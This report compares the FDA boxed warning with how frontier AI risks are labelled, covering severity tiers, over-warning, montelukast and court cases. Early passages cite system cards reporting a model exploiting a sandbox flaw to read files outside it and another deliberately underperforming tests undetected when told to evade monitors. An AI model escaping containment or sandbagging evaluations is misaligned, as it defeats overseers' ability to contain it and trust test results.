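# The FDA Boxed Warning as a Model for Labelling Frontier AI: Severity Tiers, Over-Warning and Alarm Fatigue

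## What a top-tier warning is, and why it is proposed for AI models

A boxed warning, often called a black box warning, is the strongest warning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires on a drug's label. It is a short passage in bold type inside a border, placed at the start of the prescribing information, the document from which doctors and pharmacists learn how to use the medicine. Some writers now want a similar warning for artificial intelligence (AI). The idea matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

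The US label for warfarin, a common blood thinner, begins with a box about bleeding, so a doctor who reads nothing else still sees the drug's most serious risk. The few lines in the box state that warfarin can cause major or fatal bleeding, that doctors should test the patient's blood regularly, and that patients need to know which signs of bleeding to report.

Developers of frontier models also publish risk information, in a system card, a document issued at release that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It opens with advances in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Further down the same page, in a paragraph that also covers AI research and the model's own conduct, Anthropic reports that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background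 to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Nothing in the layout sets that sentence apart, and the tests behind it fill pages 17 to 32. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model during a test, and read files outside it. This incident gets one sentence on page 4 and a section on page 96. Anthropic rates its severity as low, so that placement may be right, but a reader cannot tell from the layout which findings Anthropic considers grave.

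Other cards are better arranged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts with a numbered list of the seven most important things about the launch. The first is that the model has reached the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity. The fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that, when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. That item appears among reports of improvement, in the same type. The warfarin warning therefore differs partly in where it is placed and partly in who decides, since the FDA fixes the place and look of the box for every drug that has one, while the developer chose both in these two cards.

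The popular argument for a boxed warning compares AI with prescription drugs. *AI needs a warning label before it’s too late*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that families see a drug's risks in bold letters before anyone swallows a pill, while ChatGPT's only prominent notice is a small line about possible mistakes. The comparison is loose, because the FDA's box appears in a document for health professionals that a patient may never open. The piece also calls for warnings on every AI product about falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and help with harmful requests, a broad list for a format that the FDA reserves for the gravest risks. A more careful proposal appears in MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who with Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University wants prescription-style labels on AI systems in health care. Their model is the whole drug label,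 including approved uses, ingredients and side effects. A boxed warning is narrower, and an AI system could have either without the other.

### What a warning has to do

A warning is meant to draw attention, inform, and change a decision. On warfarin's label, the border and bold type draw attention, the words about fatal bleeding inform, and the instruction to test the patient's blood is meant to change what the doctor does. Any of these can fail while the others succeed. A doctor may notice the box but misjudge the size of the risk, or understand the risk and prescribe exactly as before.

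That second doctor may well be right, since a patient in serious danger of a stroke can be better off on warfarin despite the bleeding risk. This makes warnings hard to test. If behaviour doesn't change, the warning may have failed, or readers may have weighed it and gone ahead. If behaviour does change, the warning may have done harm by frightening doctors away from a drug that would have helped their patients. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether people noticed the warning, whether they can state the risk correctly, and what they then did. Even knowing what people did doesn't show whether fewer were harmed, which is the real aim.

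A warning must also reach someone who has a decision to make. For a prescription drug, that person is clearly the prescriber. For an AI model, it might be a company that wants to build the model into a product, a hospital that buys the product, or someone typing a question at home, and they differ greatly in how much they can do in response.

### Labels and alarms

A label is fixed text that a person reads around the time of a decision, often only once. An alarm responds to an event and sounds again whenever the event recurs. Hospital heart monitors are alarms, and so are the messages that prescribing software shows when two drugs clash. While a label can be wrong about a product, an alarm can be right about a danger in general but wrong about a particular patient at that moment. When this happens many times in a shift, staff start to respond slowly or stop responding, which hospitals call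 alarm fatigue.

Frontier models come with both labels and alarms. The weapons finding in Anthropic's card works as a label. The alarms are in the software around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters that block requests in risky areas of cybersecurity, and accepts that they will stop some harmless work. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Inside OpenAI, a system monitors Astra for misbehaviour and pages staff who can stop a running task.

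Evidence about alarms does not automatically apply to labels. A nurse ignoring the fortieth beep of the night tells us little about how a doctor treats a drug label opened a few times a year. But a label can begin to resemble an alarm when people see it often. If a doctor regularly prescribes forty drugs and half of them have a boxed warning, the doctor repeatedly sees the same border and bold type. The small warning line in ChatGPT is a clearer example, because its wording is fixed like a label's but it is in the user's view at every session.

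### Why schemes rank their warnings

Most warning schemes have levels. A severity tier is one level in a scheme that ranks risks by how grave they are and how much they should affect a decision. The words DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION on machines and electrical cabinets are an everyday example. According to In Compliance's *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*, these words have the same meanings in the main American and international standards for product labels, ANSI Z535.4 and ISO 3864-2. DANGER marks a hazard that will kill or seriously injure a person who does not avoid it, WARNING marks one that could, and CAUTION marks one that could cause minor or moderate injury. The 2023 edition from ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, also gives each word its own colours, so that a worker can recognise the level before reading the text.

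The words CAUTION, WARNING and DANGER combine two scales, severity and likelihood. WARNING indicates a worse injury than CAUTION, while DANGER indicates the same injury as WARNING but changes "could" to "will". Anyone who designs tiers for AI faces the same choice between ranking outcomes by severity and ranking them by likelihood. The choice is harder for AI because there is no accident record from which to estimate the odds of the worst outcomes.

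Both standards limit DANGER to the most extreme situations, and *ANSI Z535 Safety Headers* gives ANSI's instruction to use the word sparingly. According to MySafetySign, a sign vendor, ANSI has steadily narrowed its definition to avoid overuse and the "cry wolf" problems of the past, while the traditional definition from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, is much broader. A vendor's web page is weak evidence of a standards committee's reasons, but the logic holds without it, as a short calculation shows.

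Suppose a factory has 100 machines, five of which can kill. If only those five have a DANGER sign, workers can tell exactly which machines are deadly. If cautious managers add the sign to 45 others, every deadly machine is still marked, but a marked machine has only a one-in-ten chance of being deadly, compared with one in twenty for a machine chosen at random. The sign is then nearly worthless for identifying the deadly machines.

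Each manager has a sensible reason to put up another DANGER sign, because it takes almost no effort and offers some protection from blame after an accident. But each new sign makes all the other signs in the building less effective. This is the main reason to reserve the top level by rule, and to let someone refuse its use, rather than leave it to each manager's judgement. The drawback of such a rule is that once people expect the top word on anything serious, a hazard just below the threshold can look milder than it is.

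### The tiers that AI developers already use

Frontier AI developers have drawn up severity tiers of a kind, mainly to govern their own conduct. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches the upper one, CB-2, when it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, with some uncertainty.

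OpenAI's levels are called High and Critical. In the card for its three earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treated them all as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. GPT-6 Astra was its first model at Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public page, explains this to mean that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover unknown security flaws and devise new attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step.

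Unlike a warning, a threshold is addressed to the developer. It creates duties for the developer, and a customer may never hear of it. It also concerns what the model can do, whereas the danger to the public depends on the safeguards too. Safeguards are measures around a model that reduce harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. OpenAI, for instance, planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) starts its list of safeguards at an earlier stage, with sandboxes that contain a model while it is still under research.

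Safeguards can turn one model into two products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for their successors (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The designer of a boxed warning has to decide early whether it should cover the model's abilities, which would require the same warning on both products, or the risk that remains after safeguards, which would not.

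Outsiders can also find it hard to see where a threshold lies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the newer model falls short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what test result would have counted as reaching it. He also thought Anthropic had made the wrong decision about a separate threshold for autonomy. A public warning tied to thresholds like these would be open to the same disputes.

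### Four questions to test

The question of whether the boxed warning is a good model for frontier AI is too broad to test directly, but four narrower questions are easier to test.

To test whether a reserved top tier changes behaviour, researchers can compare prescriptions for a drug before and after the FDA adds a box, preferably against similar drugs without one, and then look at what happened to patients. The equivalent for AI would be to find out whether companies that saw a top-tier warning chose another model, used the labelled one for fewer purposes, or added checks of their own.

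Counting the models in the top tier shows whether it stays rare, and OpenAI's ratings suggest why that count matters. Astra became the first model rated Critical in cybersecurity on 3 September 2026. On 17 November OpenAI released two more with the same rating, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). If the threshold stays fixed as models improve, every frontier model may end up above it, but raising it to keep pace would mean that an ability that earns a warning one year goes without one the next.

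European drug documents largely do without boxed warnings, so they offer one way to judge whether a box improves on a good detailed document alone. System cards offer another, because developers can rearrange them without a rule requiring it. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra against its danger levels starts on page 71 of the model's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published ten weeks later, puts the same assessment straight after the short opening sections. A fair trial would compare the box with a document like the later card rather than with the worst card available.

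A boxed warning may not suit the risks of AI. The bleeding that warfarin causes happens to the person who takes it, and a doctor who wants to help that person decides whether to prescribe it. When a model helps someone build a weapon, the harm falls on people who never used the model, and the user may intend it. A hospital or a software company could act on a warning about that ability, but a person who wants the weapon would also learn from it which model to try.

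## How the FDA boxed warning is built and who decides on it

The label of a US prescription drug is a long technical document that the manufacturer drafts and the FDA approves. The newer format has three parts: a summary of about half a page called Highlights, a table of contents, and the full prescribing information, which is the complete text for health professionals in numbered sections. Risks appear in several of those sections, depending on how serious they are, how strong the evidence is and what a doctor can do about them. The boxed warning is the most prominent place for a risk.

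Two documents govern the boxed warning. Section 201.57 in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) is the law that sets the order, content and appearance of a label. eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), the government's online edition, still listed the section under the same title in July 2026. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) is nonbinding guidance for companies and agency reviewers on judgements that the regulation leaves open.

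### The levels below the box

The lowest level is section 6, adverse reactions. The FDA defines an adverse reaction as an undesirable effect reasonably associated with the drug, which leaves out events that merely happened while people were taking it. In practice, though, the section can be very inclusive. One example is montelukast (Singulair), an asthma and allergy drug. Its 2021 label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, has a table of every reaction, whatever the cause, that at least 1% of adult and adolescent asthma patients had and that was more common on the drug than on placebo. The table includes headache, at 18.4% on the drug and 18.1% on placebo, a difference that is almost no use to a doctor.

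Section 5, warnings and precautions, covers serious reactions, meaning those that lead to death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It also covers milder reactions that affect whether a doctor should prescribe the drug or how to manage the patient. The disease matters too, so nausea may belong in section 5 for a hay fever pill but not for a cancer drug. The evidence has to make it reasonable to think that the drug causes the reaction, but it doesn't have to prove it. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether the reaction is more frequent on the drug than on placebo, whether it increases with the dose, and whether it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts.

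Warnings and precautions were separate sections of a drug label until the FDA (2006) merged them in the rule that created the present format. Surveys and focus groups had shown that the distinction meant little to doctors, and tiers for AI labels could have the same problem. The rule also addressed how to weigh severity against likelihood, a choice that makers of safety signs face too. Within the merged section, now section 5, the FDA wants the most serious reactions near the top, and it gives seriousness more weight than likelihood.

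Section 4 lists contraindications, which are situations in which doctors should not use the drug at all because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. A contraindication can look much less alarming than a boxed warning, but it is stricter, because a warning leaves the decision to the doctor. Singulair's only contraindication, for people allergic to any of its ingredients, takes up a single line of ordinary type. A doctor may give Singulair to an asthma patient after weighing the psychiatric risks in the boxed warning, but should not give it to someone who is allergic to it.

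The FDA tries to keep the two kinds of language apart. It asks companies to write that a drug "is contraindicated" in patients with a certain condition, and to keep phrases like "do not use" out of section 5. It also requires stronger evidence for a contraindication. For a reaction that doctors have observed, the causal link to the drug must be well established, and a purely theoretical hazard never qualifies. If a drug has no known contraindications, the contraindications section must consist of the word "None", so that readers know nothing was left out by mistake.

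Under the regulation, the FDA may require a company to present "certain contraindications or serious warnings" in a box, particularly those that may lead to death or serious injury. The box adds no new category of risk, but summarises at the front of the labelling what sections 4 and 5 describe in detail.

### When the FDA uses a box

In its 2011 guidance the FDA describes three situations that ordinarily justify a box:

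- The drug has an adverse reaction so serious in proportion to its potential benefit that a doctor must consider it before prescribing. The guidance gives fatal, life-threatening and permanently disabling reactions as examples.
- The drug has a serious adverse reaction that proper use can prevent, or make rarer or milder. Proper use might mean selecting patients carefully, monitoring them, or avoiding a second drug.
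- The FDA approved the drug with restrictions, having concluded that it is safe only under limits on who may distribute or use it.

Warfarin fits both of the first two descriptions, since the bleeding can kill and regular blood tests reduce the danger.

The wording "in proportion to" makes severity relative to the drug's potential benefit. A reaction that would justify a box on a hay fever drug might not justify one on a drug for a lethal cancer, so a boxed drug is not necessarily more toxic than one without a box.

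Preventable reactions are the hardest to sort. Under the same guidance, one reason to put a reaction in section 5 is that careful patient selection, monitoring or avoiding another drug could prevent it, and that preventing it is necessary to avoid a potentially serious outcome. The criterion for boxing a preventable reaction is almost the same. Many reactions will meet both, and the FDA gives no rate of harm or number of deaths to separate the two. The restriction ground is much easier to apply because it depends on a decision the FDA has already made.

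In less common cases, the guidance also allows a box to highlight other information that is especially important to the prescriber, such as reduced effectiveness in some patients. A box can also identify a drug that doctors should try only after others because it carries a risk that no other drug in its class has.

The regulation ordinarily requires clinical data for a boxed warning, but serious toxicity in animals is enough where there are none. The FDA expects most boxed warnings to concern reactions that doctors have seen in patients, though it also accepts them for anticipated reactions, such as harm to a fetus. If studies in humans or animals show that a class of drugs seriously endangers fetal development, every drug in the class would usually have a boxed warning against use in pregnancy, even if nobody has observed the harm with that particular drug. The reasoning is that similar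 molecules tend to have similar effects, and that children would be injured before there was proof for each drug.

This exception has limits. For contraindications, the guidance distinguishes anticipated reactions, which are supported by pharmacology, related drugs or animal studies, from those based only on theory. The label must also state that nobody has yet observed the anticipated reaction with that drug. Boxed warnings about anticipated reactions are the closest precedent in drug labelling for a warning about an AI model whose worst effects have not occurred, although it is unclear whether a test of a model's abilities is as informative as an animal study.

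### Format and position

On a newer label the box appears twice. The complete version opens the full prescribing information, ahead of section 1, which covers the approved uses. A summary appears near the top of Highlights, after the drug's name and form, the year of its first US approval, and a notice that Highlights does not contain everything a doctor needs to use the drug safely. Recent label changes come next, followed by the approved uses and doses.

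For the complete version, the Code of Federal Regulations requires:

- a border around the text;
- a heading in capital letters, inside the border, that includes the word WARNING and conveys the subject;
- a brief explanation of the risk;
- a reference, by number, to the section or subsection with the details.

The FDA's guidance also recommends bold text, with bullets or subheadings to make it easier to read. The summary in Highlights has a similar heading, and there the regulation itself requires both a border and bold type. The summary may not exceed 20 lines, a limit that does not apply to the complete warning. A fixed sentence under the summary's heading refers the reader to the complete version.

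These rules cover drugs approved since mid-2001, and older drugs whose makers have since applied for a new use. Other older drugs may keep the previous format, which has no Highlights and opens with a description of the product and its pharmacology.

The FDA recorded the long debate behind the present design in the preamble to its 2006 rule. It first proposed reprinting the whole box in Highlights unless the text ran past 20 lines. Some commenters objected to any shortening, arguing that companies negotiate the wording of a box with the FDA and that it is already concise. Others thought printing it twice was wasteful. The agency decided that Highlights should always have a summary, and maintained that companies could condense a box without leaving out critical risk information. It also rejected a request to move the complete box into the warnings section, reasoning that such important risks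 belong in the most prominent places.

In the FDA's surveys, 80% of doctors wanted a summary of no more than half a page, and they found longer versions less useful. The rule therefore limits Highlights to half a page, but the box does not count towards the limit, so a company does not have to cut other information to make room for it. Doctors' preferences are only indirect evidence of whether the new format would change prescribing and reduce medication errors. Some commenters asked the FDA to test for these effects, but the agency considered this unnecessary, citing its own research and established findings about how people process information.

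The FDA made the boxed warning less prominent than it had planned. It had proposed putting an exclamation mark in front of the box, but commenters replied that doctors already knew what the border meant and that in small type the mark could be mistaken for the numeral 1. One suggested a stop sign. The FDA decided not to use any icon. It also decided against colour, which would have raised printing costs for little gain, and observed that using several methods of emphasis can weaken each of them. The smallest permitted type is 8 points, or 6 points for the copy inside the package, so a box can stand out from the rest of the document and still be tiny.

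The 2011 guidance applies the same restraint to the rest of the label. The FDA wants companies to use emphasis sparingly "so that its effect is not diminished", and to bold no more than one or two sentences of a subsection in section 5. If they want to emphasise something, they should also consider whether it deserves a box. This keeps the ordinary text uncluttered, but it leaves no level between a couple of bold sentences and a boxed warning, so if doctors seem to be overlooking a serious risk in section 5, the only place to move it is the box.

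### Who can add a box

For a new drug, the company and the FDA settle any boxed warning along with the rest of the label before approval. Adding a boxed warning to a drug already on the market takes a separate procedure, which either the company or the FDA can start.

The FDA's main power over label changes comes from section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007. When the agency believes a label should include new safety information, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks no change is needed. If the FDA disagrees and discussions fail, it can order the change. The process took eight weeks for Singulair. According to the FDA's *Approval Package* (2020), the agency notified the manufacturer, Merck, on 4 March 2020. Merck submitted its proposed label on 3 April, the FDA sent further revisions on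 16 April, and it approved the agreed text on 29 April.

A company normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label, but if it discovers a risk, it may add the information to the full prescribing information immediately as long as it notifies the agency, which can reject the addition later. For Highlights, the FDA must approve all changes except minor edits in advance. Since every box on a newer label needs a summary in Highlights, a company can propose a box but cannot add one without the FDA's approval. Generic versions generally have to match the brand-name label, so they must add any new box too.

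The FDA said in 2006 that it regards its labelling requirements as both a floor and a ceiling, so a company can break the law by adding an unsubstantiated warning as well as by leaving out a required one. Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to add speculative risks to their labels. The FDA argued that exaggerating risks can discourage doctors from using a beneficial drug, and that listing theoretical hazards can make the meaningful warnings lose their significance.

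This is a plausible case for having a gatekeeper, but the FDA made it as part of a legal argument that federal approval of a label should block many lawsuits in state courts over missing warnings. The Supreme Court refused to defer to that view in *Wyeth v. Levine* in 2009. The agency also based the claim about lost significance on its own finding from 1979, so the passage does not settle how much harm over-warning does.

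### The montelukast box

Singulair had warnings about mood and behaviour for more than a decade before it had a boxed warning. The FDA issued public notices about these risks in 2008 and 2009. An earlier edition of the label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, listed them in subsection 5.4, after three other topics.

When the FDA (2020) announced the boxed warning for montelukast, it acknowledged that new data on the risk were limited. It had found 82 reports of suicide in people who had taken the drug, but 48 had too little information to assess a connection, and many of the other 34 involved additional risk factors. The agency had also studied 457,377 people, comparing asthma patients on montelukast with similar patients on inhaled steroids. The rate of hospital treatment for depression was about the same in both groups (ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.24), and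 so was the rate of self-harm (0.92, 0.69 to 1.21). These results do not rule out a risk, because the study relied on insurance claims and would have missed anyone who felt worse, stopped the tablets and never saw a doctor about it.

The FDA gave two other reasons for acting. Hay fever patients had many safe alternatives, some available without a prescription, so the benefit of montelukast for mild symptoms was small. And many doctors, patients and parents did not know about the psychiatric risk, even though it was already in the label. The first reason follows directly from the guidance, because a risk can become too large relative to the benefit even if the risk itself has not grown. The second is more troubling for a system of tiers, because if regulators respond to an unnoticed warning by moving it up a tier, the top tier will grow whenever people fail to read the one below.

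The box in the 2021 label has a heading and three paragraphs. The heading, "WARNING: SERIOUS NEUROPSYCHIATRIC EVENTS", meets the requirements for capital letters, the word "WARNING" and a subject, but it does not name the specific events.

The opening paragraph states that people have reported such events with Singulair. It lists examples, including agitation, aggression, depression, disturbed sleep, suicidal thoughts and suicide, and adds that the mechanism is not well understood. It ends with a reference to subsection 5.1, where the description of the risk moved when the box was added. Neither the paragraph nor subsection 5.1 gives a figure for how often these events happen, and subsection 5.1 explains that the available data make the risk hard to quantify.

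The middle paragraph covers whether to prescribe Singulair. The benefits may not outweigh the risks in some patients, particularly those with mild symptoms that other treatments can control. For hay fever, doctors should reserve the drug for patients who have not responded adequately to alternatives or cannot tolerate them. For asthma, including exercise-induced asthma, they should consider the benefits and risks before prescribing. The hay fever instruction also refers to subsection 1.3 because the FDA narrowed the approved use at the same time. Studies of prescriptions after April 2020 therefore measure the combined effect of the box and the narrower use.

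The last paragraph of the box covers what doctors should do once they decide to prescribe the drug. They should discuss its benefits and risks with patients and caregivers and tell them to watch for changes in behaviour. If changes or suicidal thoughts appear, the patient should stop the drug and contact a healthcare provider immediately. This is the most practical part of the box, but the label cannot guarantee that the doctor and patient will have this conversation.

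The summary in Highlights reduces all this to five bullet points: patients have reported serious neuropsychiatric events, and doctors should discuss the benefits and risks, monitor for symptoms, stop the drug immediately if they occur, and reserve it in hay fever for patients whom other treatments have failed. The summary preserves the instructions well but omits suicide. Highlights does not mention suicide elsewhere either, so a doctor who reads only that page will not learn that the events include deaths. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's assurance in 2006 that a summary need not lose critical information. The 20-line limit does not justify the omission, since the five points leave room for one more.

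Along with the box, the FDA required a Medication Guide for patients, a plain-language leaflet that pharmacists are to give out with the drug. The guide has no black border. It opens with a warning, presented as the most important information about Singulair, that serious mental health problems have happened in people taking it. The list of symptoms that follows includes suicidal thoughts and actions.

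## How many drugs carry a boxed warning, and why boxes are added and removed

About a third of US prescription drugs have a boxed warning, which is a lot for a warning meant for the most serious risks. The exact figure is uncertain because the FDA publishes no official list of boxed drugs, so researchers compile their own lists and use different rules for what counts as one drug.

### Counting boxed drugs

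The most recent count, in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), is 626 drugs with boxed warnings, in 250 classes. In December 2025, Bindel and Seifert searched FDALabel, the FDA's online database of labels, for every label with a boxed warning. The search often returned many products with the same active ingredient, so they went through the results by hand and listed each ingredient once. They left out fixed-dose combinations, merged close variants such as the different botulinum toxins, and checked the newest label for each drug.

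They then sorted the contents of the boxes into 22 risk categories, such as liver damage, infection and dependence. A drug received one listing for each category in its box, however many reactions the box named. This gave 1,016 listings, about 1.6 per drug. Heart and circulation problems were the most common category, with 165 drugs, followed by immune and allergic reactions, with 106. The number of listings shows how varied a drug's risks are, not how dangerous, so a drug with a box about one often fatal reaction gets fewer listings than a drug with a box about three milder problems in different categories.

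The total depends heavily on how drugs are counted. FDALabel contains 201 allergenic extracts with boxed warnings, which are preparations of pollen, mould and similar substances that doctors use in allergy care. Bindel and Seifert counted these by class because listing each one would have distorted the statistics. Counting them separately would have brought the total to about 800.

The People's Pharmacy's *Does Your Medicine Have a Boxed Warning?* quotes a 2010 research letter by Christine Cheng and colleagues, who found 416 boxed drugs on the market. A later count, also with Cheng as lead author and based on labels from July 2012, found 650. The number almost certainly did not rise by more than half in two years and then fall to 626. The three counts used different methods, so comparing 416 with 626 cannot give a growth rate for the 15 years between them.

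### What share of drugs have a box

An estimate of the share of drugs with boxed warnings is more reliable when the same researchers count boxed and unboxed drugs by the same rule. Cheng, Kapusnik-Uner and DeLizza (2014) did this in the 2012 count, published as *Prevalence and Therapeutic Classifications of FDA-Approved Prescription Drugs With Boxed Warnings*. They reviewed 14,264 prescription labels on DailyMed, the National Library of Medicine's public label website, and confirmed each box against the FDA's own copy of the label. They found a box on 4,940 labels, or 35%. The share was also 35% when they grouped labels for the same drug together (650 of 1,848 groups).

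FDA researchers later found a similar share in a narrower sample. In *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA*, Wu, Ingle and colleagues (2019) found boxed warnings on 367 of 1,164 single-ingredient drugs, or 31.5%. "About a third" is therefore a defensible estimate, although the data are several years old. Dividing Bindel and Seifert's count of 626 by either team's total would not update it, because the two counts would follow different rules.

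Doctors probably see boxes more often than these shares suggest, because popular drugs are slightly more likely to have one. Cheng and colleagues found a box on 39 of the 100 most used drugs in 2012, and *Comprehension of Top 200 Prescribed Drugs in the US* (2018) reports one on 81 of the top 200. A patient taking five drugs picked at random from a list where 39% have a box would have about a 92% chance of taking at least one boxed drug. Real prescriptions are not random, so this is only a rough guide to how common boxes have become.

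Boxed warnings cover some kinds of harm more than others. When Wu and colleagues searched the labels for standard medical terms, "death" was the most common term in the boxes, appearing in 124 of 367. Allergic reactions, which range from trivial to fatal, appeared in 3% of boxes but 31% of warnings and precautions sections. The boundary is much less clear for other harms, such as heart attack, which appeared in 34 boxes and 193 warnings and precautions sections. A doctor therefore cannot assume that a risk of heart attack will be in the box.

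The FDA can also take a drug off the market, which is a stronger measure than any label. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists only 78 drugs that the agency withdrew between 1955 and 2026. Withdrawal is clearly rarer than a boxed warning, though the two counts do not form a ratio because the 78 covers seven decades and the 626 covers a single month. Boxed drugs are often dangerous but still worth keeping on the market.

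### Why boxes accumulate

The FDA adds boxes more often than it removes them. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* (Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues, 2024) examined the agency's database of safety labelling changes from January 2015 to January 2024. Excluding duplicates and incomplete entries, it counted 65 new boxes, 151 revised ones and nine removals, or about seven additions for every removal. These totals are approximate because the database often lists brands with the same warning separately. Two-fifths of the changes date from 2023, when the FDA revised the boxes on opioid painkillers and on stimulants as whole groups.

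When one drug gets a boxed warning, others in its class often get one too. Bindel and Seifert found 19 boxed opioids, 19 boxed drugs in the class that includes ibuprofen, and 11 boxed ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug. Drugs in a class tend to share a warning, such as fetal harm for ACE inhibitors or addiction and slowed breathing for opioids. A new drug can carry a box from its first day on sale because of problems seen with an older drug in its class.

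Giving drugs in the same class a shared box is usually good pharmacology. It also means that 626 boxes represent far fewer than 626 separate dangers, and a doctor who knows the opioid warning doesn't have to learn it 19 times. But while a shared box can give a doctor reason to think twice about prescribing an opioid, it doesn't help them choose a safer one.

Officials who want to avoid blame will also tend to add a warning, because they face more pressure over injuries than over missed treatment. If a drug injures people and its label had no prominent warning, the victims can be identified and the FDA has to explain itself. But hardly anyone connects the label with the continued illness of people whom a warning frightened away from a drug that would have helped them.

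The withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after evidence that it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke, was a very visible failure of this kind. According to Medical Xpress' *Boxed warnings are common in novel therapeutics* (2014), 18% of new drugs approved between 1996 and the withdrawal had a box at approval, compared with 36% of those approved between the withdrawal and 2012. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, links the rise to Vioxx and to the FDA's new safety programmes. The timing is consistent with officials becoming more defensive but doesn't prove it, because the drugs themselves may have changed. Biological products, for example, were more likely than conventional drugs to have a box at approval.

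The share of new drugs with a box has not clearly kept rising either. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?* (2025) reports a figure of 22% for a set of drugs approved between 2020 and 2024. That set contains only small-molecule drugs taken by mouth, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier groups.

The FDA adds many later boxed warnings because a new harm has been discovered, rather than out of caution. Trials before approval are usually too small and too short to detect a rare harm, which appears only once large numbers of people take the drug. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of 222 new drugs in which the FDA added 61 boxed warnings over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. If nobody knew about a harm at approval, no labelling policy could have put the warning on the first label.

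### The over-warning argument in court

Drug companies have their own reason to add warnings, because patients can sue them in state courts for failing to warn but cannot easily sue over a warning that was too strong. In 2006 the FDA argued against over-warning. By that reasoning, a jury that punishes a company for omitting a warning may be punishing it for following a label the agency deliberately kept short. The US Supreme Court has considered this argument twice.

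*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Phenergan, an injectable drug for nausea. A Vermont clinic gave it to Diana Levine, a professional musician, by IV push, which means injecting it directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery, she developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned about gangrene from injection into an artery, but it did not tell doctors to avoid IV push. A jury decided that it should have, and awarded her about $7 million.

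Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not obey both the Vermont jury and the FDA, which had approved the label. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. Companies may strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, so Wyeth could have acted on its own unless there was "clear evidence" that the agency would have refused. The majority gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 position because the agency had reversed its earlier one without inviting comment from the states or the public.

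The majority observed that the FDA was unlikely to act against a company for strengthening a warning, and that neither Wyeth nor the government could name a case in which it had. A company therefore had much more to fear from omitting a warning than from adding an unnecessary one. The majority did not examine whether too many warnings harm patients. In September 2009, six months after the judgment, the FDA required a boxed warning about gangrene on injectable versions of the drug.

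The Court was more receptive to concerns about over-warning in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 people who took Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, suffered unusual thigh bone fractures and sued Merck for not warning them. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 to let it add a warning about stress fractures, but the agency rejected the proposed wording. The Court accepted that the FDA ranks information on labels partly to prevent over-warning, so that minor risks do not overshadow major ones and speculative risks do not deter patients from taking a drug.

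The Court also held that clear evidence requires a company to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The justices sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether Merck had met the test. The ruling recognizes over-warning as a legal concern, but only after a company has asked for the warning and the FDA has refused it. A cautious company therefore has a good reason to propose even doubtful warnings, so that it has any refusal on file.

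Both lawsuits concerned the ordinary text of a label, so they probably explain the length of warnings and precautions sections better than they explain the number of boxes. A company cannot add a box without the FDA's agreement, and it seldom wants one. A box may reduce sales, and if it concerns a serious hazard, FDA rules bar reminder advertisements, which give a drug's name but not its use. A new box can also lead to lawsuits. According to Rajendran and colleagues, the 2020 montelukast box prompted parents to sue the manufacturer for not warning them sooner.

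### How boxes come off

The FDA has published criteria for adding a box, but Rajendran and colleagues found no proper rules for removing one. Removal has usually depended on new evidence that the risk is smaller than the agency believed, and collecting that evidence can take years.

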